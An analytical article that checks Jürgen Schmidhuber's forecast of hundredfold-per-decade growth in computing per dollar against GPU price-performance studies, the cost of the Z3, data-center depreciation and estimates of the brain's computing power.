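# Schmidhuber's forecast that computing per dollar grows a hundredfold per decade

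## Stating the forecast so that it can be checked

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist best known for the long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that learns from sequences such as speech and text. He directs the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and is scientific director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory.

Since at least 2001, Schmidhuber has also forecast how fast computer hardware will improve. His forecasts assume that the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys grows by a constant factor every decade. If this continues, a machine will eventually have the raw computing power of one human brain, and some decades later a machine will have that of all human brains together. Raw computing power means only operations per second, so a machine could match a brain by this measure and still lack the software to do what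 a person does. He separately forecasts that the software will keep up.

The forecast is hard to check against price lists because Schmidhuber has changed both the growth factor and the machines it refers to. In the 2000s he put the factor at about 1,000 per decade, and today he puts it at 100. The machines have changed from the fastest in the world to small, cheap devices.

### The quantity and the arithmetic

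The forecast is about price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, usually measured in operations per second per dollar. People often cite two other trends in its place. One is Moore's law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip and, as usually quoted, covers neither price nor speed. The other is the speed of the world's largest machines, which can grow faster than price-performance for as long as someone will pay for bigger machines. If a new supercomputer is 1,000 times faster than an old one but costs ten times as much, price-performance has risen only 100-fold.

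If price-performance grows by a factor F per decade, it doubles every 10 × log 2 / log F years and grows by F^(1/10) − 1 each year. A factor of 100 means a doubling every 1.5 years, or growth of 58% a year. A factor of 1,000 means a doubling every 1.0 year, or growth of 100% a year. Although these doubling times differ by only half a year, over 30 years the hundredfold rule multiplies price-performance by a million and the thousandfold rule by a billion.

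### The statements from 2001 to 2026

The oldest statement in the record is a 2001 web page, reprinted in The History of Computing Project's *Timeflash*. Schmidhuber wrote there that computers get roughly 1,000 times faster "by cost" each decade, and called this a slightly revised variant of Moore's law. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002), a technical paper on a search algorithm, he used the same rate to predict a billionfold speed-up over 30 years. *The New AI* (2003) gives a date for brain-scale machines but no rate. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) contains the fullest early version. A conference paper, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), adds a forecast for 2031.

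Schmidhuber stated the rate more loosely in a TEDx talk in Lausanne in January 2012, whose transcript appeared as *When creative machines overtake man* (2012). By 2017 he had settled on a rate. In April of that year, in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years. He repeated this in an essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, and in a talk at Lake Como, *True Artificial Intelligence will change everything*. The journalist Sibahle Malinga, reporting on his September 2022 keynote in Riyadh in *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI* (2022), quoted him on "a factor-of-100-per-decade".

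In his latest remarks, he applies the rule to the AI investment boom. The best known, from 2025, is that a $500 billion data center will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. The source is a second-hand post headed *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* on the forum of the search engine Mojeek, so the wording may not be exact. The substance is fairly reliable, because he made the same argument at length on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2026, according to a machine transcript, StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026). Two months later, in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he compared the cost of computing in 1987 with its cost today.

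| Statement | Rate | Kind of machine | Target | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, web page (The History of Computing Project) | 1,000 per decade | "machines" | one brain | about 2020, as the most frequent estimate |
| | | fastest | a million brains | 2041 |
| | | affordable | a million times all brains | 2141 |
| 2002, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* | 1,000 per decade | not stated | a billion times faster | in 30 years |
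| 2003, *The New AI* | none | fastest | one brain | 2015 |
| 2006, *New Millennium AI* | about 1,000 per decade | "some computers" | one brain | 2015 |
| | | individual | approach all brains | 2030–2040 |
| 2007, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* | about 1,000 per decade, per euro | many computers | more than one brain | about 2020 |
| | | supercomputers | 10,000 brains | 2031 |
| | | cheap | many brains | 2031 |
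| January 2012, Lausanne talk | 100–1,000 per decade per Swiss franc, 100 per dollar | not stated | more than one brain | "soon" |
| April 2017, Deutsche Telekom | 10 per five years | not stated | a million times cheaper | in 30 years |
| 2017, Scientific American | 10 per five years, per dollar | cheap | a network the size of the human cortex | in 25 years |
| | | cheap | all brains | "a few decades later" |
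| 2017, Lake Como talk | 10 per five years | small device | one brain | in "not so many years or decades" |
| | | small device, same price | all brains | 50 years after that |
| September 2022, Malinga | 100 per decade | small device | one brain | "very soon" |
| | | small device | all brains | 50 years after that |
| 2025, forum post | 10 per five years (implied) | data center | falls from $500 billion to $50 billion | in five years |
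| July 2026, StationLM | 10 per five years | data-center chips | $1,000 billion loses $900 billion | within five years |
| September 2026, technical note | about 100 million since 1987 | not stated | none | none |

Some of the dates don't follow from the rates given with them. The date in Schmidhuber's 2017 essay does. The essay starts from LSTMs with about a billion connections and ends at 100,000 billion, and growth by a factor of 100,000 takes exactly 25 years at tenfold every five years. (The target is a number of connections, which depends on memory as much as on speed.) The 2006 dates are too early for their own rate. Getting from one brain to ten billion at a thousandfold per decade takes 33 years, so a start in 2015 leads to about 2048, and the earlier date holds only if "approach" is read loosely. The date of 2141 is too late. If the fastest machines equal a million brains in 2041,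 the thousandfold rate takes them to a million times all brains in the 2070s, and even with two more decades for prices to fall, affordable hardware arrives before 2100.

The data-center remarks also assume that hardware is worth what it would cost to buy the same computing new. That is a reasonable first guess for the chips, but a data center also contains buildings, cooling and a grid connection, which do not get ten times cheaper every five years. The July 2026 version is more careful because it covers only GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI. It is still a claim about future resale value, and a slowdown in price-performance growth would show up in chip prices long before anyone sold a data center.

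### How 1,000 became 100

None of the papers from 2002 to 2007 listed above contains the hundredfold figure. The ones that give a rate put it at a factor of about 1,000 per decade. The change came between 2007 and April 2017, with the Lausanne talk as a halfway point.

Schmidhuber's earlier number, 1,000 per decade, matched a published estimate of the time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had plotted the power per cost of 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, put the latest pace at 1,000 times every ten years, up from 1,000 times every twenty. Schmidhuber's 2006 paper cites the book that contains the plot. His two factors also match two versions of Moore's law. Moore's original observation of 1965 was a doubling every year, which gives a factor of 1,024 per decade, and the popular version,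 a doubling every 18 months, gives about 100. Schmidhuber may have moved from one version to the other, but he does not say so.

The only reason he gives is the currency. In Lausanne, Schmidhuber forecast growth by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per Swiss franc but only 100 per dollar, because the dollar was losing value so quickly. A falling dollar does lower the per-dollar figure, but it fell too little to explain the top of his range. A dollar bought about 1.7 francs in January 2002 and a little over 0.9 in January 2012, so the exchange rate accounts for a factor of about 1.8 over the decade. Growth of 100 per dollar would then be about 180 per franc, near the bottom of his range. To turn 1,000 per franc into 100 per dollar, the dollar would have had to lose nine tenths of its value against the franc.

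The change also affects Schmidhuber's account of the past. In 2007 he described the 1990s and 2000s as decades in which hardware got roughly 1,000 times faster per euro. He says the later rule, 100 times per decade, has held since Konrad Zuse built the Z3, the programmable computer of 1941, so it contradicts his earlier figure for those two decades. His recent estimate for 1987 is consistent with the lower rate. In September 2026 he put the cost of computing in 1987 at about 100 million times today's. Over those 39 years, a rate of 100 per decade gives a factor of about 60 million, while 1,000 per decade gives 500 billion. The same note puts the cost in the mid-1990s at 100,000 times today's, where the hundredfold rule implies between one and three million, so these are round numbers rather than measurements.

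The 2007 paper started from supercomputers at 1% of a brain and a speed-up of "at least a million" by 2031, which gives at least 10,000 brains. Under the hundredfold rule, the speed-up over those 25 years is 100,000, which gives 1,000 brains. The brain-scale date of 2015 was about the fastest computers, while the "very soon" of 2022 was about a little device, so the two together don't show that the forecast slipped.

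### The other argument for 2040

Schmidhuber expects what he calls the Omega point around 2040, when revolutions will follow one another without pause. The name comes from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and others call much the same idea the singularity. Schmidhuber bases the date partly on hardware and partly on a pattern in history.

*The New AI* gives a short version of the pattern that uses only the history of computing. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later. The theory of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing and the machines of Zuse followed a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed half a century later, in 1990. If each gap is half the one before, the next breakthrough is due 25 years later, in 2015, and all the gaps after 1990 add up to 50 years, so the series ends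 in 2040. Schmidhuber called the exercise a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking".

The long version covers 40,000 years. In the 2006 paper Schmidhuber set the end point at 2040, assumed a lifetime of 80 years, and counted backwards in powers of two. Modern humans leave Africa 2^9 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture begins at 2^7, writing appears at 2^6, the Greeks lay the foundations of science at 2^5, and so on down to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. He allowed each date an error of about 10%. In the Lausanne talk he used the same history, but made the time from each event to the end point a quarter of the previous one instead of half. This leaves out every other event and puts the next one ten years before the end point, in about 2030.

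The 10% margin applies to the time between an event and the end point. For agriculture it is about a thousand years either way, so agriculture would fit an end point of 2040 or 2400 equally well. Only the last few entries can be used to distinguish 2040 from 2100, and their importance is the hardest to judge because they are so recent.

Schmidhuber himself raised stronger doubts about the pattern. He was born in 1963, would like to see the Omega point and should not expect to live long past 2040, so he may be picking events that place it within his lifetime. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who notes printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concludes that history will converge around 1540. He suggested that people and history books may give equal space to successive periods of the past, each twice as long as the one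 after it. Anyone who remembers the past this way will see events speeding up towards the present, whatever the date. If that explains the pattern, it is not evidence that history will converge around 2040. The pattern is not evidence about hardware in any case, so a test of the price-performance rule can leave it out.

### What a checkable version must fix

Under the hundredfold rule a factor of ten is worth five years, which makes it easy to see how much each loose term matters.

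The first things to specify are the currency and the treatment of inflation, because the rule is about money. The choice between franc and dollar changed the result by a factor of 1.8 in one decade, equivalent to a little over a year of the forecast growth. Inflation makes little difference from one year to the next, but American consumer prices have risen roughly twentyfold since 1941, equivalent to six or seven years of that growth.

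The kind of machine matters far more. If a $100 million supercomputer and a $1,000 desktop offer the same speed per dollar, the supercomputer is 100,000 times faster, and at the forecast rate $1,000 desktops will take 25 years to reach its current speed. A predicted date for computers to match a brain is therefore of little use unless it specifies the computer's price.

Schmidhuber counts "multiplications" in 2001, "elementary operations" in 2017 and "instructions" in 2026, without specifying in any of these places how many bits each number uses. If a chip doubles its speed each time the number of bits is halved, it runs 16 times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. That equals six years of the forecast growth without any fall in the chip's price.

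The figures on Schmidhuber's 2001 page multiply out to 10^16 operations per second for one brain. In 2017 he put the ceiling for ten billion brains at 10^30, or 10^20 for each. The later figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, but it is 10,000 times higher, a difference of 20 years at a hundredfold per decade. He recognized the problem in 2001, when he wrote that underestimating the synapses by a factor of 1,000 would mean a delay of "a decade or so". At the hundredfold rate, the delay would be 15 years.

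The date must also be specific enough to check. Schmidhuber's papers of the 2000s gave specific years, but he has also used the phrase "very soon", which is too vague to test. In Lausanne he said both that computers would "soon" be faster than brains and that creative machines would pass human brains in computing power "in a few decades". The forecast for all brains has the same problem, because its 50 years start only when the first brain-scale device goes on sale, and he has not said what price or speed would qualify.

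## Measuring the growth of computing per dollar

Published measurements of growth in computing per dollar, converted to a factor per decade, range from about 4 to more than 300. A factor of 100 is close to the average since the 1940s, but most measurements of graphics and AI chips over the past 20 years are lower, between about 15 and 55. Part of the spread reflects real changes in the pace of progress, and the rest comes from choices researchers make before they calculate the growth rate.

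### Machines, prices and dollars

A researcher can track the machine that offers the most computing per dollar in each era, whatever its technology. *moores law over 125 years* (2023), a blog post that extends a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, does this by switching from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to GPUs and then to chips designed only for neural networks. This method suits Schmidhuber's rule, which starts with a machine made of relays. The drawback is that the machines do different kinds of work, so a chip that mostly multiplies matrices can't replace a desktop computer.

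Tracking only one kind of chip misses the gain from switching to another kind, and the result still depends on which models are included. In 2022 the research organization Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted a trend to their peak 32-bit speed per dollar. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is a factor of 17 per decade. The factor was 28 for the 26 models that machine-learning researchers commonly used and 10 for the best-value model of each month. Epoch suspected that the 28 partly reflected laboratories moving to better GPUs rather than faster progress in the hardware.

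Prices are hard to find. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected 102 GPU models from 2007 to 2025 but found release prices for only 68, because NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its top chips and big customers negotiate. Release prices are fixed and comparable, but the prices buyers actually paid, which must be estimated, are closer to what the rule is about.

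Epoch AI measured computing per dollar in a 2026 analysis of 24 AI chips, weighting each chip by how much customers spent on it in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it used the companies' procurement costs. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because NVIDIA's price includes a large profit margin. Under the hundredfold rule, computing per dollar takes about two years to grow by a factor of 2.5.

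Constant dollars are the better unit over long periods because, in nominal dollars, a general rise in prices looks like slower technical progress. Epoch's 2026 growth rate is 49% a year in constant dollars, or a factor of 54 per decade, and 45% a year in nominal dollars, or a factor of 41. Del Sozzo and colleagues used nominal prices and found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, or a factor of 31 per decade. If inflation is 2.5% a year, that factor is about 39 in constant dollars.

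### Peak speed and achieved speed

Most of the GPU studies use the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. This figure is available for nearly every chip and doesn't depend on anyone's software, but real programs run slower than the peak. NVIDIA's figures also assume a boosted clock rate that, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, a chip can hold only for a limited time.

The alternative is to time real programs. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched inflation-adjusted CPU prices to scores on a standard set of benchmark programs. They found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. The benchmark scores rose about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2023, or about sevenfold per decade, before accounting for changes in price.

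Peak speed also leaves out memory. In the NVIDIA data, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory grew by only 7.8% a year per dollar, or about a doubling per decade. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data, as large language models often do when generating text, speeds up little with faster arithmetic.

### The gain from smaller numbers

Halving the bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs gained 16-bit hardware in 2016, tensor cores (units that multiply blocks of 16-bit numbers) in 2017, and 4-bit formats in 2024.

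Measuring computing per dollar in a fixed number format leaves out the gain from moving to smaller formats. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI-generated content, calculated the trend for data-center GPUs with and without that gain. When every chip was measured in 16-bit arithmetic, the cost of a unit of speed fell 30% a year, so computing per dollar grew 35-fold per decade. When each chip was measured in the smallest format its tensor cores support, the cost fell 41% a year, and computing per dollar grew 196-fold per decade. Growth was therefore about a third of the forecast hundredfold or about twice it, depending on the format used.

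NVIDIA says its chips became 1,000 times faster at AI in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit ones, which accounts for a factor of 4. The second also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when half the numbers in each small group are zero. Without these two changes, the speedup is about 130-fold, and this figure doesn't account for price.

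Counting the smaller formats is reasonable if the program works equally well with them, as many neural networks do. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and halving the format twice more would leave a single bit. Even if each halving doubled the speed, the two together would multiply it by only 4, which is three years of growth at the forecast rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues call further shrinking implausible. In shifting to smaller formats, NVIDIA has also cut back the 64-bit hardware that much scientific computing needs, and the 64-bit speed of its best chips peaked in 2022.

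### The record since the 1940s

The oldest data are the most favorable to Schmidhuber. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, concluded that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. That equals a hundredfold per decade, though the figure is rounded. The economist William Nordhaus found growth of 55% a year, or 80-fold per decade. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's data give 83-fold, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's give 61-fold. The agreement among these estimates is weaker support than it seems, because Nordhaus's data and Muehlhauser and Rieber's both come largely from Moravec.

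For FLOP/s per dollar, AI Impacts found a tenfold rise only every 7.7 years, or twentyfold per decade. That figure is based solely on Sandberg and Bostrom. A Wikipedia table showed a tenfold rise every four years, but AI Impacts set it aside because it had only two entries before 1990.

The pace also varied. According to Moravec, computing per dollar rose a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, or 32-fold per decade. Nordhaus put growth in the 1960s and 1970s below 30% a year (less than 14-fold per decade) and growth from 1980 to 2001 at around 80% a year (more than 350-fold per decade). Official American estimates differed too. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* cites annual price declines between 25% and 45%, which correspond to 18-fold and 395-fold growth per decade. The factor of 100 is an average of slow and fast decades.

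Around 2000, a thousandfold rise per decade looked reasonable. Moravec's online book extract, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gave a doubling time of two years up to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the latest data suggested processor speed was doubling every 12 months, or rising a thousandfold in ten years. In a postscript of 2000, he argued that the quantity to watch was computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and said it had historically grown at the same pace.

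Both extrapolated from the fastest few years on record. AI Impacts found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years over the quarter century to about 2015, or by a factor of 316 per decade. Over the most recent six to eight years, it found tenfold growth only every 10 to 16 years, or a factor of between 4 and 10 per decade, using peak 32-bit speed and a CPU benchmark. One well-understood cause of the slowdown is that clock speeds stalled after about 2004, when engineers could no longer shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power per unit of chip area. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next 15 years.

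### Graphics and AI chips since 2006

Later studies of GPUs and other AI chips found faster growth than the 4- to 10-fold per decade that AI Impacts reported, but only one of their trends, which counts the full gain from smaller number formats, exceeds a hundredfold per decade.

| Source | Hardware | Measure of speed | Factor per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | all types, since the 1940s | MIPS | 100 |
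| | | FLOP/s | 20 |
| | all types, about 1990–2015 | MIPS or FLOP/s | 316 |
| | cheapest hardware, about 2011–2017 | 32-bit peak or benchmark | 4–10 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 17 |
| | 26 machine-learning GPUs | 32-bit peak | 28 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit peak | 15 |
| | | 16-bit peak | 31 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | data-center GPUs | 16-bit peak | 35 |
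| | | smallest format | 196 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips bought 2023–2025 | peak speed × bits | 54 |

Epoch's 2026 figure has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, or a factor of 22 to 159 per decade, so it doesn't rule out the hundredfold rule. It covers only 12 quarters. Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Multiplying speed by the number of bits removes most, but not all, of the benefit of smaller number formats, because the newest Blackwell chips are about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, rather than twice as fast.

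Because the record is so short, the estimated growth rate depends on how the trend is drawn. Epoch's line fitted through all 12 quarters gives a factor of 54 per decade, while the first and last values alone, 5.6 × 10^11 and 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, give 28. One odd quarter has less influence on a fitted line. Two endpoints are more useful when they are far apart and each machine is well documented, as in Epoch's comparison of the P100 with the GB300. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar. Over the nine years from 2016 to 2025, that is a factor of 55 per decade.

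*super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that doubling times of two to three years are poor guides to the future. The post adds one AMD gaming card to Kurzweil's chart and finds the trend since 1900 essentially unbroken in 2023. The chart can't show whether growth has slowed recently, because it spans more than a century and a decade of slower growth barely shows on it. The GPU studies cover less time but measure the recent pace directly. Epoch's 2022 interval for all GPUs is 13-fold to 22-fold growth per decade, far below Schmidhuber's hundredfold. In his 2022 keynote, Schmidhuber applied his rule to the same period, saying, according to ITWeb, that a computer cost 100 times as much in 2012 as in 2022.

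### What the price of a Z3 buys

Schmidhuber counts from the Z3, so the rule can be tested over its full length. *Z3*, Horst Zuse's web page about his father's machine, gives 0.8 seconds for an addition, 3 seconds for a multiplication and a cost of about 50,000 Reichsmarks. "One operation per second" is therefore a fair description of its speed. At the official exchange rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar, the machine cost about $20,000. American consumer prices have since risen about 18-fold to 2021 and 22-fold to 2026, which makes the cost roughly $370,000 in 2021 dollars and $450,000 in 2026 dollars. The exchange rate is the weakest part of this estimate because Germany controlled its currency. The Z3 was also a prototype with no market price.

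For 2021, Schmidhuber gives 10^16 operations per second at the Z3's price. This is exactly 100^8, the rule applied to eight decades, so it appears to be calculated from the rule rather than measured. The leading AI chip of the time was NVIDIA's A100, which cost about $12,000 according to Epoch. The 2026 speeds below are based on the best values in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. The 4-bit figure assumes $55,000 for a B300, the highest price in their dataset.

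| Number format | Operations per second, 2021 | Operations per second, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^15 |
| 32-bit | 5 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^16 |
| 4-bit | – | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Hundredfold rule | 1 × 10^16 | 1 × 10^17 |

In 2021 the rule was almost exactly right for 16-bit arithmetic if the money bought only chips, but a working computer costs more. NVIDIA's DGX A100, a complete machine with eight A100s, sold for $199,000 at its launch in 2020. At that price, $370,000 would have bought a combined speed of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, which is half of Schmidhuber's figure and puts progress a year and a half behind his forecast. Without the adjustment for inflation, the budget would be $20,000, less than the price of two A100s, and the result would be about 20 times too low.

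The Z3 used 22-bit numbers. The closest modern comparison is with the 32-bit row, because tensor cores round those numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them. For that row, the rule predicted twice as much computing per dollar as the hardware delivered in 2021, and nine times as much in 2026. Only 4-bit arithmetic still meets the prediction.

Averaging growth since 1941 hides how much the pace has changed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same inflation-adjusted sum bought only 2.3 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2021, while the forecast implies tenfold growth over five years. Yet the average since 1941 is still 84-fold per decade. Even the 64-bit figure for 2026, which is 100 times lower than the forecast implies, gives an average of 58-fold per decade.

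In the 2022 keynote, Schmidhuber also said computers could do "almost a billion billions of operations per second" for a fraction of the Z3's price. That is about 10^18, roughly 60 times what his rule gives for that year. A supercomputer reached that speed in 2022, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Whether a data center loses nine tenths of its value in five years

Under the hundredfold rule, Schmidhuber's $500 billion data center would be worth $50 billion after five years. It would be worth about $68 billion at Epoch's 2026 rate of 49% a year, and about $122 billion at Epoch's 2022 rate. The 49% rate is in constant dollars, but an actual sale would be in nominal dollars. The nominal rate is 45% a year, which gives a value of $78 billion.

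On Epoch AI's figures, the GB300, released in 2025, provides about 3.6 times as much computing per dollar as the A100, released in 2020. A buyer could therefore have replaced $500 billion worth of A100s with about $140 billion worth of GB300s. The loss in value approaches nine tenths only for a company that could get the TPU v6e at Google's own cost, which would reduce the replacement cost to about $55 billion.

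Market prices have fallen more slowly still. Epoch estimates that a new H100, NVIDIA's leading chip before Blackwell, cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Under the rule, it should have fallen to about $12,000. To match the GB300's price-performance, an H100 would have to cost about $11,000. Few buyers were still paying $26,000, however. Spending on H100s and the closely related H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. A used chip would also sell for less than a new one.

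Two other trends have opposite effects on the value of old hardware. Computing per watt has improved faster than computing per dollar, so an old chip can become too expensive to run before it becomes cheap to replace. But according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, demand from AI data centers has caused a shortage of memory chips, which has raised memory prices. If new hardware costs more as a result, old hardware keeps more of its value. A loss of 70% to 85% over five years fits these figures better than Schmidhuber's 90%, at least for the chips.

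## Checking whether brain-scale hardware is cheap

At late-2025 prices, chips with the raw computing power of one human brain cost about $1,000 using a low estimate of that power and about $1 billion using the highest figure Schmidhuber has given. The verdict on his forecasts therefore depends far more on the choice of estimate than on the exact growth rate.

### How the brain estimates are built

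Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because robot-vision programs do a similar job to the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, and scaling up by volume gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

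This estimate covers the computing an efficient program would need to do the brain's work, leaving out the detail of individual neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. The weakest step is scaling by volume. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12 instructions a second. Moravec also cited Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain figure. That supports the estimate only if Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it, which Moravec found plausible but had no way to measure.

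On a 2001 page that The History of Computing Project reprinted, Schmidhuber multiplied 10 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses (the connections between neurons) and by 100 multiplications per synapse per second, which gives 10^16 multiplications per second. The figure of 100, which he called a frequent guess, is probably too high. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 signal per synapse per second, mainly because the brain's energy supply couldn't support much more. At one multiplication per signal, Schmidhuber's synapses would need only 10^13 to 10^14 multiplications per second.

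Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. The main calculation multiplies the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by the low rate at which neurons fire, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. One operation per signal is enough if a signal only adds to or subtracts from the receiving neuron's voltage. The top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, allows about 100 operations per signal, to cover learning and more complicated behavior inside the neuron. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough.

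Some estimates are much higher. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the network needed seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that running such a network for every neuron would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but doesn't treat this as strong evidence because a smaller network might do the same job. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers also estimated 10^21 FLOP/s and concluded that brain-scale computing was out of reach for this century. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to Dettmers, describes the question as open.

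Schmidhuber did not derive the ceiling of 10^20 operations per second per brain in his 2017 essay for Scientific American. The essay describes a cortex with about 1.5 × 10^14 connections, so the ceiling allows nearly 700,000 operations per connection per second, compared with 100 in 2001.

### What a brain's worth of chips costs

Epoch AI's average for late 2025 is 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 9 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar for 16-bit numbers.

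The average uses each chip's best number format, so it understates the price of 16-bit computing. NVIDIA's GB300, the chip buyers spent the most on at the end of 2025, matches the average almost exactly in 4-bit arithmetic but falls a third below it in 16-bit arithmetic. It costs about $42,000, according to Epoch, and performs about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. The last two columns of the table extend the average price, in constant dollars, at the forecast rate and at Epoch's measured rate of 54-fold per decade.

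| Brain estimate | Operations per second | Cost at average price | Cost in GB300s | Year it costs $1,000, at 100 per decade | At 54 per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,100 | $1,700 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | $11,000 | $17,000 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Schmidhuber, 2001 | 10^16 | $110,000 | $170,000 | 2036 | 2038 |
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10^17 | $1.1 million | $1.7 million | 2041 | 2044 |
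| Schmidhuber, 2017 ceiling | 10^20 | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion | 2056 | 2061 |

The dates depend more on the brain estimate, which can move them by up to 35 years, than on the growth rate, which moves them by five at most. Even for Dettmers's estimate of 10^21, the chips would cost about $11 billion, which is far from cheap but affordable for the largest technology companies.

The prices in the table are for chips alone. The DGX A100 of 2020 cost about twice as much as the eight chips inside it, so a complete computer might cost double. But the cost would halve if 8-bit numbers are precise enough for the signals at synapses, as Carlsmith guesses they are.

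Moravec forecast that brain-scale machines would be cheap in the 2020s, and defined cheap as about $1,000. That forecast looks good for arithmetic. A complete computer built around GB300s would cost around $3,400 for each 10^14 operations per second, and that price would fall to $1,000 before 2030 at either growth rate in the table. Google's own cost for enough TPU v6e chips to reach 10^14 is already about $440. Grace (2015) converted Moravec's 10^14 instructions into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which would make the target even easier to reach.

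Moravec's speed target was for general-purpose instructions, but most of a GB300's speed comes from circuits that only multiply matrices. Moravec also expected a brain-scale machine to need 100 million megabytes of memory, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. That is one byte for each instruction per second, roughly the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, or one byte for about every 9,000 operations per second. Hardware that just meets the speed target at the forecast price therefore has only about a nine-thousandth of the memory Moravec expected.

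Schmidhuber's 2022 statement that a small device would match a brain "very soon" is harder to defend. On his own estimate of 10^16 operations per second, the chips alone still cost more than $100,000 in 2025, and a $1,000 version is about a decade away. His statement holds up better on Carlsmith's central estimate, which a single H100 roughly matches. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second and cost about $26,000 in 2025.

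Even at a higher price, the hardware may still be cheap for some purposes. Grace argued that a machine able to replace a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million if it lasted three years. By that standard, hardware for 10^16 operations per second is already affordable, and the obstacle is getting it to do the worker's job.

### Brains in the fastest machines

Schmidhuber's forecasts for supercomputers are easier to test, because the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year since 1993. It uses the Linpack benchmark, which solves large systems of equations with 64-bit numbers. Schmidhuber estimated that the supercomputers of 2006 had roughly 1% of a brain's computing power, and in two papers written that year he forecast that supercomputers would match one brain by 2015 and 10,000 by 2031.

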